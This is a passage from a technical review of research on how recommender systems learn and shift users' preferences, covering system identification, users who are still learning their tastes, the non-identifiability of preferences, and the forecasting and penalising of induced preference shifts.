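Keeping the user's taste stable leads to lower ratings. The mixture is rated about 0.8 each time, while the single jazz record is soon rated almost 1, so the system that changes taste would again have the higher average rating.

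To design the mixture, the service has to know the listener's starting taste. Dean and Morgenstern proved that noiseless ratings can identify it, at least among nearby alternatives, if the items shown cover every direction and the service knows the step size. The jazz record alone isn't enough, since listeners with tastes of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) would always give it the same rating. After one jazz play, their ratings of an instrumental record at (0, 1) would be 0.45 and −0.45, which distinguishes them. The service can then undo the known effect of the jazz record to recover each listener's starting taste.

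Noise makes recovery much harder. Take two listeners whose preference vectors start at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). At first they would rate the instrumental record 0.6 and 0.8. After ten plays of the jazz record, they would rate it 0.013 and 0.023. The gap has shrunk about twentyfold, so a designer who only started recording then would need nearly 400 times as many ratings to detect it at the same noise level. Collecting those ratings would also change the listeners' preferences. Dean and Morgenstern left estimation from noisy ratings to future work.

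### When the rule of change is unknown too

A designer rarely knows the step size, or even whether liked items attract. Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, studied how to learn the preference dynamics themselves from one sequence of items and ratings. (Neural networks can also estimate hidden tastes, without equations this simple.) Their model is

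$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = u_t^\top C x_t + z_t$$

Here *x* is the hidden taste, *u* the item shown and *y* the rating. The matrix *A* describes how much of the taste carries over to the next step, *B* how items change the taste, and *C* how taste turns into ratings. The noise term *w* disturbs the taste, as when a friend takes the listener to a concert, while the noise term *z* disturbs only the rating.

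The item appears in both equations because it changes the user's taste and also determines which part of that taste the rating measures. The rating of a jazz record measures how much the user likes jazz, but not whether they prefer sung or instrumental music. Engineers call these ratings bilinear because they are linear in the taste when the item is fixed, and linear in the item when the taste is fixed.

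This model can't represent biased assimilation, because an item's effect on the user's preferences doesn't depend on whether the user likes it. It can represent mere exposure if *A* keeps a share 1 − *α* of the old preferences and *B* adds a share *α* of the item.

### Two users with the same settled rating

With a single number for taste and no noise, it is easy to see what ratings can and cannot reveal. Let *u* be 1 for jazz and −1 for folk, and write the three matrices as ordinary numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. The service plays jazz until the ratings settle. The taste stops changing when each play adds exactly as much as fades away, and the rating is then

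$$y = \frac{cb}{1-a}$$

For a slow listener with *a* = 0.9 and *cb* = 0.1, this is 1.0. For a fast listener with *a* = 0.5 and *cb* = 0.5, it is 1.0 as well. More jazz would only produce more ratings of 1.0 from both. The service then switches to folk:

| Folk plays since the switch | Slow listener's rating | Fast listener's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
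| 4 | −0.46 | 0.75 |

Both listeners give the first folk record the same rating because they still have the taste that the jazz left them with. That record then changes their tastes by different amounts before they rate the second. The slow listener's taste, in rating units, becomes 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the second folk rating is −0.8. The fast listener's taste becomes 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0, so the rating is also 0. Eventually both will rate folk at 1.0, but the slow listener won't rate it positively until the eighth play.

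Which kind of listener a service has matters to designers who plan to change what it shows. If the service played folk to each listener three times and then stopped, it would conclude that one had grown to like folk and the other disliked it, when the two differ only in how quickly their tastes change.

### Learning from pairs of items

The general method works by tracing each rating back to earlier items. Today's taste consists of what the last item added, plus what remains from the item before it, and so on. With a single number for taste, and leaving out noise, the rating is

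$$y_t = u_t\,\big(cb\,u_{t-1} + cab\,u_{t-2} + ca^2b\,u_{t-3} + \dots\big)$$

Engineers call the coefficients *cb*, *cab*, *ca*²*b* and so on Markov parameters. They measure, in rating units, how much an item shown one, two or three steps ago affects the current taste. They are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, … for the slow listener and 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, … for the fast one. Both series add up to 1.0, and playing only jazz lets us learn only that sum.

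If the service chooses between jazz and folk by a coin flip each time, it can estimate *cb* and *cab* separately. To estimate *cb*, it multiplies each rating by the current item and the previous item, then averages the results. Multiplying by the current item turns the factor *u* in the rating into *u*² = 1. Multiplying by the previous item likewise removes the previous item from the *cb* term, while every other term is as likely to be positive as negative and averages to zero. Using the item before the previous one instead gives *cab*, and dividing *cab* by *cb* gives *a*.

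A permanent liking for jazz would average out in the same way, as it did with the single coin flip in the jazz and folk experiment. (The published model has no permanent tastes: without new items or disturbances, the taste fades to zero.)

When items have several features, Sattar and colleagues estimate all the coefficients together by least squares, regressing each rating on the products of the current item's features with those of each recent item. The Markov parameters become the matrices *CB*, *CAB*, *CA*²*B* and so on, whose entries measure, for example, how an instrumental record yesterday affects the liking for jazz today.

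The method needs two conditions:

- **Fading memory.** Without new items or disturbances, the taste must shrink towards zero over time. Engineers call such a system stable. The regression only includes the last *L* items, and under this condition anything older makes little difference if *L* is large enough.
- **Varied exposure.** The products of current and past items must vary in every direction, a condition called persistence of excitation. Independent random items achieve this. A service that always shows the same item makes every product the same, so least squares can't divide the total effect among the coefficients.

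When both conditions hold, the error in the estimated Markov parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* for *T* ratings, up to logarithmic factors. For the slow listener, if the rating noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and there are no other disturbances, estimating *cb* = 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 730 coin-flip plays. Halving that error takes about 2,900 plays in total.

That is for a single feature. With *p* features, there are *p*²*L* coefficients to estimate. A fast listener's memory falls below 1% within seven steps, so 20 features require 2,800 coefficients. A slow listener's memory takes 44 steps to fall that far, so the same 20 features require 17,600 coefficients. At one film a night, the slow listener would need 48 years to supply one rating per coefficient. The proof requires more ratings than that, by a factor of about *L*, though Sattar and colleagues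 hope that better mathematics can remove this factor.

The tests used only synthetic data, from simulated systems with five hidden dimensions and three item features. The best history length was longer for systems with longer memory. With a history of 50 items, the error rose to a peak at 500 time steps, where the number of usable ratings equaled the 450 unknown coefficients, and then fell as more data was added. Near that point, plain least squares fits the noise as if it were a pattern.

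It would also be hard to persuade a streaming service to show items at random, because the theory's standard design shows users items they dislike as often as items they like. Sattar and colleagues note that the items needn't vary equally in every direction, as long as they vary somewhat in each. A service could therefore vary its choices less in directions where it expects complaints, but it would learn less about the user's preferences in those directions.

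### The scale of taste stays hidden

Even unlimited ratings wouldn't determine the hidden taste. Suppose every item changes a listener's taste by twice as much as the designer thinks, but each unit of taste counts for half as much in the ratings. This doubles *b* and halves *c*, leaving *cb*, *cab* and all the other Markov parameters unchanged. The ratings are then identical for every sequence of items, though the hidden taste is twice as large.

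When the hidden preference vector has several dimensions, the designer can also rotate or stretch it without changing any rating, as long as the matrices *A*, *B* and *C* change to match. The system is therefore identifiable only up to a similarity transform. The standard Ho-Kalman algorithm computes one version of these matrices from estimated Markov parameters, but the individual numbers in the corresponding preference vector needn't represent recognizable preferences, such as a taste for jazz.

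The designer can still identify *Cx*, which determines the rating the user would currently give each item, apart from noise. This is enough for most practical purposes. But knowing only *Cx* is a problem for a designer who wants to keep taste stable, because stretching the hidden space changes the angle between two tastes. Dean and Morgenstern avoid the problem by assuming that ratings are simple inner products, with known item vectors and tastes of length 1. Without those assumptions, the designer can measure how far a user's taste has moved only by the change in predicted ratings for an agreed list of items.

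Both papers also assume that the designer knows the numbers describing each item. Dean and Morgenstern point out that services often learn these numbers from many users' ratings, with methods that treat everyone's taste as fixed.

### When an item's effect depends on the current taste

Under biased assimilation, the same record pushes two users in different directions. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems*, studied systems where the effect of an input depends on the hidden state in this way:

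$$x_{t+1} = \Big(A_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{p} u_{t,k}\,A_k\Big)\,x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

The matrix that multiplies the user's taste at each step now depends on the item's features, so whether a taste fades can depend on what the service shows. Suppose a taste for jazz is multiplied by 1.1 after every jazz record and by 0.3 after every folk record. The taste grows without limit if the service plays only jazz, but soon dies away if it alternates jazz and folk. The theory therefore requires memory to fade under every allowed sequence of inputs.

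The number of coefficients also grows much faster. Each item in between changes how much of an earlier item's effect remains, so the regression needs a separate coefficient for every combination. With three features and a history of ten items, it has about 1.05 million coefficients per output, compared with 90 in the previous model. A history of that length is typically the minimum for recovering a system with five hidden dimensions. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, but it starts much larger.

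This paper's experiments also used only synthetic data. Random inputs of equal length gave better estimates than inputs drawn from a bell curve, which are occasionally very large. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, suggests that carefully designed inputs could avoid the explosion in coefficients, but does not prove it.

These results don't yet cover biased assimilation. The 2025 paper assumes that the output measures the hidden state directly, whereas a rating also depends on the item. The tutorial's learning theorems allow for bilinear changes in taste or bilinear ratings, but not both. Biased assimilation also breaks the fading-memory condition, because the effect of a person's starting taste never fades. If a service keeps playing the same jazz record to two people, one slightly in favour of jazz and one slightly against,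 they end up at opposite extremes.

### Why estimating and steering can't be separated

Engineers who control a system they can't observe directly usually estimate its state first, then pick the best action as if the estimate were exact. For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, separating these two steps is optimal, a result known as the separation principle. It holds because the choice of action doesn't affect the precision of the next measurement.

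With ratings, it does have an effect. Suppose the designer's uncertainty about a listener's taste for jazz has a variance of 1, the noise in the ratings has a variance of 0.25, and *c* = 1. After a rating of item *u*, the remaining variance is

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{1} + \dfrac{u^2}{0.25}}$$

A pure jazz or folk record (*u* = 1 or −1) reduces it to 0.2, and a mild one (*u* = 0.5) reduces it to 0.5. A record halfway between the two (*u* = 0) leaves it at 1, because the predicted rating is zero whatever the listener's taste.

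Suppose the service is meant to keep the listener balanced between jazz and folk, and it estimates that the taste is zero. If the estimate were exact, the best choice would be a neutral record, which doesn't change the balance. But neutral records give no information about the listener's taste, so the estimate stays at zero and the service plays another one. If friends meanwhile turn the listener into a jazz enthusiast, the service won't detect the change.

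Sattar and colleagues show in their tutorial that this failure is general. When an action can affect both the state and the quality of the measurement, the best policy usually isn't a linear function of the estimated state. The action recommended by the separation principle can even be a local maximum of the expected cost, so a small change in either direction would lower it. This happens when measurements could be precise but the designer is still very uncertain, which is probably the case for a service with a new user. Separation remains optimal only for the last action, because nothing learned from it can be used.

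The tutorial recommends planning with both the estimate and its uncertainty. For each possible sequence of actions, the system predicts how much the measurements will reduce the uncertainty and how much that will help later. In simulations of a mechanical system with six hidden dimensions, this cut the total cost by up to nearly 40% compared with the separated approach. The planner chose actions further from zero to learn more, which slightly raised the part of the cost due to the actions. This method takes much more computation, though, and is not guaranteed to be stable or close to optimal.

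For the balanced listener, the service could pick jazz or folk at random instead of playing neutral records. In the model with linear preference dynamics, the pulls cancel on average, and each rating gives information about the current taste. Dean and Morgenstern's mixture of records works similarly, since the variety that holds the taste in place also covers the directions needed to measure it. The drawback is that the taste shifts back and forth after every record.

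### Recommendations that respond to ratings

The error guarantees depend on the service choosing items without using the ratings. One of the bounds in the 2024 paper by Sattar and colleagues covers any sequence fixed in advance, random or not. An ordinary recommender doesn't meet this condition because it shows more of whatever the user has just rated highly.

Suppose a concert puts someone in the mood for jazz for a few weeks. They rate a jazz record highly, the service plays more jazz, and the ratings stay high because the mood lasts. A regression on this log may attribute the concert's effect to the records. According to the tutorial, learning from inputs that depend on earlier outputs is an open problem for bilinear systems, and such inputs may not vary enough for learning unless the designer adds some randomness.

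## Users who are still finding out what they like

In the models that recover tastes from ratings, users may answer noisily but are never systematically wrong about what they like. Real users often are systematically wrong, especially about things they haven't tried. As experience corrects their beliefs, their choices can change while their tastes stay the same. This was explanation C for the jazz and folk listeners.

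Suppose a film service offers two users a choice between a new documentary and a comedy that both know well and value at 5. The doubtful user thinks the documentary has a 40% chance of being good, and would value it at 10 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, so it is worth 4 to them on average. The confident user is sure the documentary is good but values it at only 4. Both choose the comedy. If the documentary is in fact good, recommending it leaves the doubtful user 5 better off than the comedy would, and the confident user 1 worse off.

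Until one of the two users watches the documentary, the service can't tell them apart by their choices. This is true even if their choices are noisy, because the logit formula gives both users the same 27% chance of picking it. The same record would also fit a user who would value a good documentary at 100 but thinks this one has a 4% chance of being good.

### Why economists ask people what they expect

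Manski (2004) argued in *Measuring Expectations* that, in economics generally, many combinations of preferences and expectations can produce the same choices when people don't know how their options will turn out. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people value fairness.

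Manski imagined six types of proposer. Some want as much money as possible for themselves, while others care equally about both players' payoffs. They also differ in how likely they think the responder is to accept. With $10 to share, they would make these offers:

| Chance of acceptance, according to the proposer | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
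| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four are selfish. A selfish proposer with the beliefs in the last row expects to keep $2.50 on average by offering $5 (a 50% chance of keeping $5), but only $2.40 by offering $4 or $6.

Economists usually avoided the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski found this implausible, because people trying to predict the results of their choices face the same difficulties as economists, who often disagree. A wrong assumption can also badly distort the conclusions. If teenagers ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings when deciding whether to go to college. Similarly, a designer who assumes that users know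 how good the documentary is would conclude that the doubtful user dislikes good documentaries.

Manski's remedy is to ask people for their beliefs as probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. The film service could vary the alternative to the documentary and find that both users switch to the documentary once the alternative is worth less than 4. If it also asks how likely the documentary is to be good, one says 40% and the other 100%. Dividing 4 by these probabilities gives the value of a good documentary to each user, 10 and 4. (This assumes that a bad documentary is worth nothing to either of them and that they weigh outcomes by their probabilities.)

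People's stated probabilities are sometimes accurate and sometimes far off. In a 1994 survey of American workers that Manski describes, men put their chance of having no health insurance a year later at 15% on average, and 15% of the men in a new sample the next year had none. But men put their chance of being burgled at 16% and women put theirs at 17%, while only 5% of the men and 3% of the women in the new sample had been burgled. In another survey, teenagers aged 15 and 16 put their chance of dying before they turned 20 at 20% on average, about 50 times the historical rate.

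Such errors don't make the answers useless for explaining choices, because people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. It would be a problem if people gave a number that played no part in their decisions, which seems possible for the teenagers.

The wording of these questions also matters. When Manski and a colleague asked students what they would earn with a degree, the researchers avoided telling them to imagine choosing college, because a person who chooses something probably has reasons to expect it to go well. A service that asks "How much would you enjoy a documentary you had picked?" invites the same assumption, so it should ask about a particular documentary instead.

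### Helping someone who is still learning

The doubtful user could benefit from trying the documentary even without knowing whether it is good. They expect 4 from the first viewing, 1 less than the 5 they would get from the other option, but afterwards they know which is better. If their 40% estimate is accurate, there is a 40% chance that they gain 5 on each later choice, or 2 on average, so the expected gain from the second viewing already exceeds the expected loss from the first. A user who always picks what looks best at the moment will never try the documentary and so never learn whether it is good.

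Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied how a system could help a user who is still learning what they like. In each round, the user asks for an option, but the system can deliver a different one. The user learns from experiencing the option they get. The system sees what the user asked for but not how much they enjoyed what they got.

A system can easily help someone who already knows their tastes. If they request their favourite more often than any other option, the system can deliver whatever they have requested most. Chan and colleagues proved that its total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs.

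The same rule can fail badly with a user who is still learning. Suppose comedies always give a reward of 0.5, while documentaries give 1 with a 70% chance and 0 otherwise. If the first documentary gives 0, a user who goes by their average experience so far may ask only for comedies from then on. The system keeps delivering them, so neither learns that documentaries average 0.7, and the user loses an average of 0.2 per round indefinitely.

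If the user most often requests the option with the best average so far, the system can avoid this trap by delivering every option from time to time, less and less often but never stopping, and otherwise delivering the most requested one. The user's averages then become accurate, and the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

Users who learn poorly on their own can be easier to help than users who learn well. For example, a user following a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift asks for the same option again after a success and switches to another at random after a failure. This strategy does poorly in the long run because a single failure drives the user away from even the best option. But the system can infer the result of each round from the next request, since the user repeats a request only after a success. It can therefore choose as well as if it had seen the rewards itself.

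To test this, Chan and colleagues simulated users choosing 50 times among four options, each with its own fixed chance of a reward of 1. Always picking the best option would earn 40 on average. The assisted win-stay-lose-shift user fell only 3.5 short of that, while the best unassisted strategy fell 3.2 short. The table shows how many rewards each type of user gained or lost through the system's help.

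| How the user chooses | System has the right model of the user | System assumes the user already knows their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks the best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
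| Plans almost optimally (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Even with the right model, the system slightly harmed the user who planned almost optimally, because it was a neural network whose training had not found the best way to help. Assisted users did better the more their first five requests revealed about which option was best, so users who chose less randomly were easier to help. This suggests that honest use of a "more like this" button could help a recommender more than a user's skill at exploring alone, since pressing the button reports the result directly.

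The last column shows that when a designer mistakes learners for experts, four of the five types do worse than they would without any help. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had a system estimate the options' rewards from a user's first five requests. For users who mostly picked the option with the best average reward so far, treating them as experts made the estimate worse than ignoring their requests.

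Assuming the wrong kind of learner can also do harm. The user who made 10% of choices at random got worse results under every model except the correct one. The system trained to help that user was the most versatile and also improved results for every other user except the near-optimal planner.

In one version, the system must either choose an option itself or let the user choose. After training, it first tried all the options for the user, then let the user choose for a while to see which one they favoured, and finally kept picking that one. When trained for users who already knew their tastes, it skipped the first stage.

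All of these users were simple computer programs. Real people may follow none of the five strategies, or change strategy once they notice that the system is overriding their requests.

### Giving users experience before relying on their choices

Users can't try every item in a large catalogue, but they can apply what they learn from one item to similar ones. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe each item by a list of features and give the user a fixed taste for each feature. The user doesn't know these tastes exactly. In each round, the recommender shows two items, and the user picks the one that seems better. Consuming it improves the user's estimate of their own tastes. The recommender sees only which item they picked.

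The central assumption concerns how quickly the user's estimates improve. With high probability, the user's error about an item *a* after *t* rounds is at most

$$c\,t^{\gamma}\sqrt{a^\top V_t^{-1} a}, \qquad V_t = V_0 + \sum_{s<t} a_s a_s^\top$$

The matrix *V* adds up the user's experience in each direction, including any from before they joined (*V*₀). If a listener has heard *n* records that differ only in being jazz or folk, the square root for a jazz record is 1/√*n*. So a listener who has heard 100 such records, but only 4 that differ in being sung or instrumental, could be five times as wrong about an instrumental record as about a jazz one.

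The constant *γ* describes how slowly the user learns. At 0, the user's error shrinks as fast as the error from averaging noisy ratings. At 0.5, it might never shrink, and the recommender cannot learn the user's tastes, so the theory requires *γ* to be below 0.5. Users may also be curious about unfamiliar items and favour them, or be wary of them. They can switch between the two from one round to the next, as long as the effect on their choices stays within a similar limit.

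When users are still finding out what they like, their mistakes don't average out over many choices as random noise would, yet most algorithms that learn from pairwise choices treat them as random noise. For example, a listener who wrongly thinks they dislike instrumental music will turn down an instrumental record that would have been their favourite, and turning it down prevents them from discovering the mistake.

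The paper's algorithm, Noise-Robust Active Ellipsoid Search, tracks a region containing all the tastes the user could plausibly have. It looks for two items that would split this region across its widest part. If the user picks the first, they probably have one of the tastes that favour it, so the algorithm discards most of the others, keeping some in case the user made a mistake.

When the margin is so wide that the user's choice would rule out little, the algorithm gives the user more experience instead. It offers two items that each combine the direction in which the user has the most experience with the one in which they have the least. For a listener who knows jazz well but doesn't know whether they prefer sung or instrumental music, it would offer an instrumental jazz record and a sung one, at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) in the coordinates used earlier. Whichever they pick, they learn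 something about the unfamiliar feature. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm stops learning and always recommends the item it estimates the user would like best.

A user who already knew their tastes would not need this preparation. The theorem for that case guarantees an error below 0.1 after about 205 comparisons with five features and about 3,650 with 20, because the number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

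When the user is still learning, the regret over *T* rounds grows in proportion to *d*²*T*^(1/2+*γ*) for *d* features, up to logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, *T*^(1/2+*γ*) is 100 when *γ* is 0, about 630 when it is 0.2, and about 4,000 when it is 0.4. Yao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always do better than order *d*√*T*, so their algorithm is nearly optimal in *T* for fast learners. The lowest achievable regret for slow learners remains an open question.

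In simulations, the algorithm had less regret than three standard methods for learning from pairwise choices. One of the three did reasonably well with users who had broad experience, but much worse with users whose experience was uneven. In an earlier model, from *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), the recommender had even less information because users could only accept or reject one item at a time. The recommender could still find the best item, but the bound on the number of recommendations it needs grows in proportion to 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the chance of picking the wrong item. Reducing that chance from 10% to 1% could therefore take ten times as many recommendations.

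Yao and colleagues avoid Manski's problem by assuming that experience eventually corrects people's beliefs. This assumption is weaker than assuming that beliefs are correct from the start, and it makes late choices more informative than early ones. But they also assume that experience changes nothing else. If hearing instrumental jazz makes a listener like it more, as the mere exposure effect predicts, the rounds meant to inform the listener will also change the taste that the algorithm estimates. The algorithm would treat this change as the listener learning what they had always liked.

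### Working out beliefs and weaknesses from behaviour

A designer who can't ask people or give them experience can try to infer their beliefs and preferences together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for people walking through a small simulated town to find lunch. Their model includes many possible walkers, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they think are open, how random their choices are, and how strongly immediate rewards tempt them. It calculates how likely each walker would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most plausible ones.

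The model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. $100 now is worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2, and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

In one example, a walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café and avoids a shorter one past a doughnut shop. Perhaps they prefer the café but know they would give in to the doughnuts. But the long route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. If the walker didn't know that, they may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The model keeps both explanations, and what it infers about the walker's taste for noodles depends on what they knew. If they thought the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles a lot. If they knew it was closed, the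 walk gives no evidence either way.

Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same walk, and the three most common kinds of explanation matched the three most plausible under the model. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation.

In another test, a walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a 59% chance that the walker preferred the café, although counting visits would favor doughnuts, because the detour suggests that the doughnuts were a temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed. With so few people, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

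Agreement between a model and human judges also doesn't show that either is right, because nobody knows what an imaginary walker really wants. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need other ways to evaluate such models.

### The same behaviour with opposite preferences

The model of the walkers works because it allows for only a few types of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without such a restriction. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all sources of error, such as biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

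Someone who watches a thriller every evening may love thrillers and be good at choosing what they love. They may also have no preferences and watch thrillers out of habit, or hate thrillers and have a planner that always picks what they hate most. The proof of the general result is short, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

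More observations don't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer could still make serious mistakes when acting on the person's behalf, because whatever the observer does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. The absurd explanations are simple by this measure, because a program that reproduces the behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that the person wants nothing, or that they want to do exactly what they do. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little length, because it takes only two minus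 signs, one on the rewards and one on the planner.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This is a conjecture, and it is hard to prove without first defining what counts as sensible. The other results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any explanation short. But the reversed explanation alone is a serious problem for a designer, because a recommender that acted on it would show people what they like least.

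### What can separate taste from belief

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge what others want, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour alone. A designer has to build in similar assumptions. Three examples each rule out a user who always picks what they hate most: Yao and colleagues assume that mistakes shrink with experience, Chan and colleagues usually tell the system how the user learns, and Evans and colleagues allow only false beliefs, temptation and random errors.

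Assumptions about users' tastes can also help. Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025), in *Latent Preference Bandits*, assume that every user has one of a few known rankings of the options. Five films can be ranked in 120 ways, but if only four of those rankings occur, a few ratings may be enough to tell which one a user has. The method doesn't need to know how generous the user's ratings are, because only the order matters. However, the designer needs a source for the list of rankings, and a wrong list would lead the system to a wrong answer.

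Manski's belief questions add information that choices lack, but the designer still has to assume that people answer more or less sincerely and know their own minds. Without that assumption, a suitably strange planner could explain any answer, because answering a question is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. Still, assuming sincerity is much easier to defend than assuming that people's expectations are correct.

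A third option is an information experiment, in which the service changes what some users believe and checks whether their choices change too. Suppose 1,000 users have all picked the comedy, and the service truthfully tells a random 500 of them that the documentary is good. If half of the informed users switch and none of the others do, half of the informed group were doubtful users. This works only if users trust the message and it changes nothing but their beliefs. The second condition is hard to check, as the experiments with displayed star ratings show, because a high rating might also make people enjoy a programme more.

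A free trial would be more convincing than a message, but as with the assigned week of jazz or folk, researchers couldn't tell whether it had changed users' beliefs or their tastes. A message alone avoids this problem, at least until the users who switched have watched the documentary.

### When the recommender's own beliefs are wrong

So far, the beliefs in question have been the user's beliefs about the options. The recommender also has to estimate things it can't see, and engineers call that estimate a belief too. Both kinds appear in the example of the walkers: the walker believes that the noodle shop is open, and the observer gives some probability to the walker believing it. (Users can also have beliefs about which options the recommender will show them next.)

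Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study errors in a system's belief about a hidden state. Their main example is an AI assistant that learns what people value from their comparisons of pairs of interactions. The quality of an interaction depends on a hidden state, such as the user's goal. The assistant infers this state from what it can observe, using a learned model of how the state changes and what the user does in each state. When the model is slightly wrong, the inferred states are wrong too, and the assistant learns rewards from incorrect descriptions of the interactions.

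A simplified example shows why more data may not fix this. Suppose users are tired half of the time. They choose a comedy over a documentary 80% of the time when tired and 20% of the time when alert. The system labels their mood correctly 80% of the time and treats every label as certain. Users it labels as tired will choose the comedy 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The logit formula turns this into a utility gap of 0.75, but the real gap for tired users is 1.39. With more data, the estimate would get closer to 0.75 rather than 1.39.

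The general theorem bounds the error in the learned rewards by the sum of three terms:

$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{C_2\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}} + C_3\sqrt{\zeta}$$

Here *N* is the number of comparisons, *ε* is the average error in the system's belief about the hidden state, and *ζ* is a setting that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons barely cover some features. More comparisons shrink only the first term. With the paper's choice of *ζ*, the other two terms are proportional to √*ε*, so halving them requires cutting *ε* to a quarter of its value. Ignoring constants, the first term falls to the size of the others after about 1/*ε* comparisons, and from then on a better model of the user helps more than extra comparisons.

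The theorem's constants grow exponentially with the length of the interactions and can be enormous, so it doesn't help in planning how many comparisons to collect. It also gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error could be much smaller.

The system's errors about the hidden state could also build up over time, because each new estimate starts from the last. Zolnouri and Cayci proved that the expected error stays limited if the influence of past states fades quickly enough. In the example with tired and alert users, a mood that lasts into the next session 60% of the time and otherwise flips always meets their condition. A mood that lasts 90% of the time meets it only if the user's behaviour reveals almost nothing about their mood. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system might still track such a mood well. But the guarantee suits passing moods much better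 than lasting tastes, such as the brand preferences that people kept for decades after moving across state lines.

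## Predicting from old logs how a new recommender would shift preferences

Before replacing one recommender with another, a designer may want to know how the new one would change users' tastes. Usually the only evidence is a log of what earlier recommenders showed and what users picked. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to make this forecast without assuming a formula for how tastes change. They tested it on simulated users and then trained recommenders to avoid changes in taste that might be unwanted.

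### A hidden state that depends on the menu

In their model, a user's internal state consists of their current preferences and anything else that affects their later behaviour, such as what they expect to see next. At each step the recommender shows a menu, the user picks an item, and the state changes depending on the menu. An item can therefore affect users just by being on the menu, whereas Agarwal and Brown's memory vector counted only chosen items.

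In a hidden Markov model, the state is unobserved, and the next state depends on the current state but not on earlier ones. The standard version uses the same rule for moving between states at every step, but here the rule varies with the menu, which makes the model non-homogeneous.

A designer who knew how users choose and how their tastes change could track a user's tastes with Bayes' rule. Suppose a listener is equally likely to be a jazz fan or a folk fan, and fans pick their favourite genre from a mixed menu 80% of the time. If the listener picks jazz, the probability that they are a jazz fan rises to 80%. If 10% of each group switch to the other genre after a mixed menu, the probability at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

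The next menu contains only jazz, so the listener's choice reveals nothing about their taste. But if such a menu turns 30% of folk fans into jazz fans and no jazz fans into folk fans, the probability that the listener is a jazz fan still rises from 74% to 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.3 ≈ 82%. To forecast tastes under a new recommender, the designer would continue these calculations with the menus that the new recommender would show.

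### Learning the forecast from choices

Real designers don't know the conversion rates. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, to estimate preferences from the history of menus and choices. The network outputs a probability for each possible preference state *u*. A choice model supplied by the designer turns these probabilities into a prediction of the next choice *x* from menu *s*:

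$$P(x \mid s, \text{history}) = \sum_u P(x \mid u, s)\, P(u \mid \text{history})$$

If the network gives a 74% chance that the listener is a jazz fan, the predicted chance of a jazz choice from a mixed menu is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 64%. Training adjusts the network to make the logged choices more probable, without using any record of listeners' true preferences.

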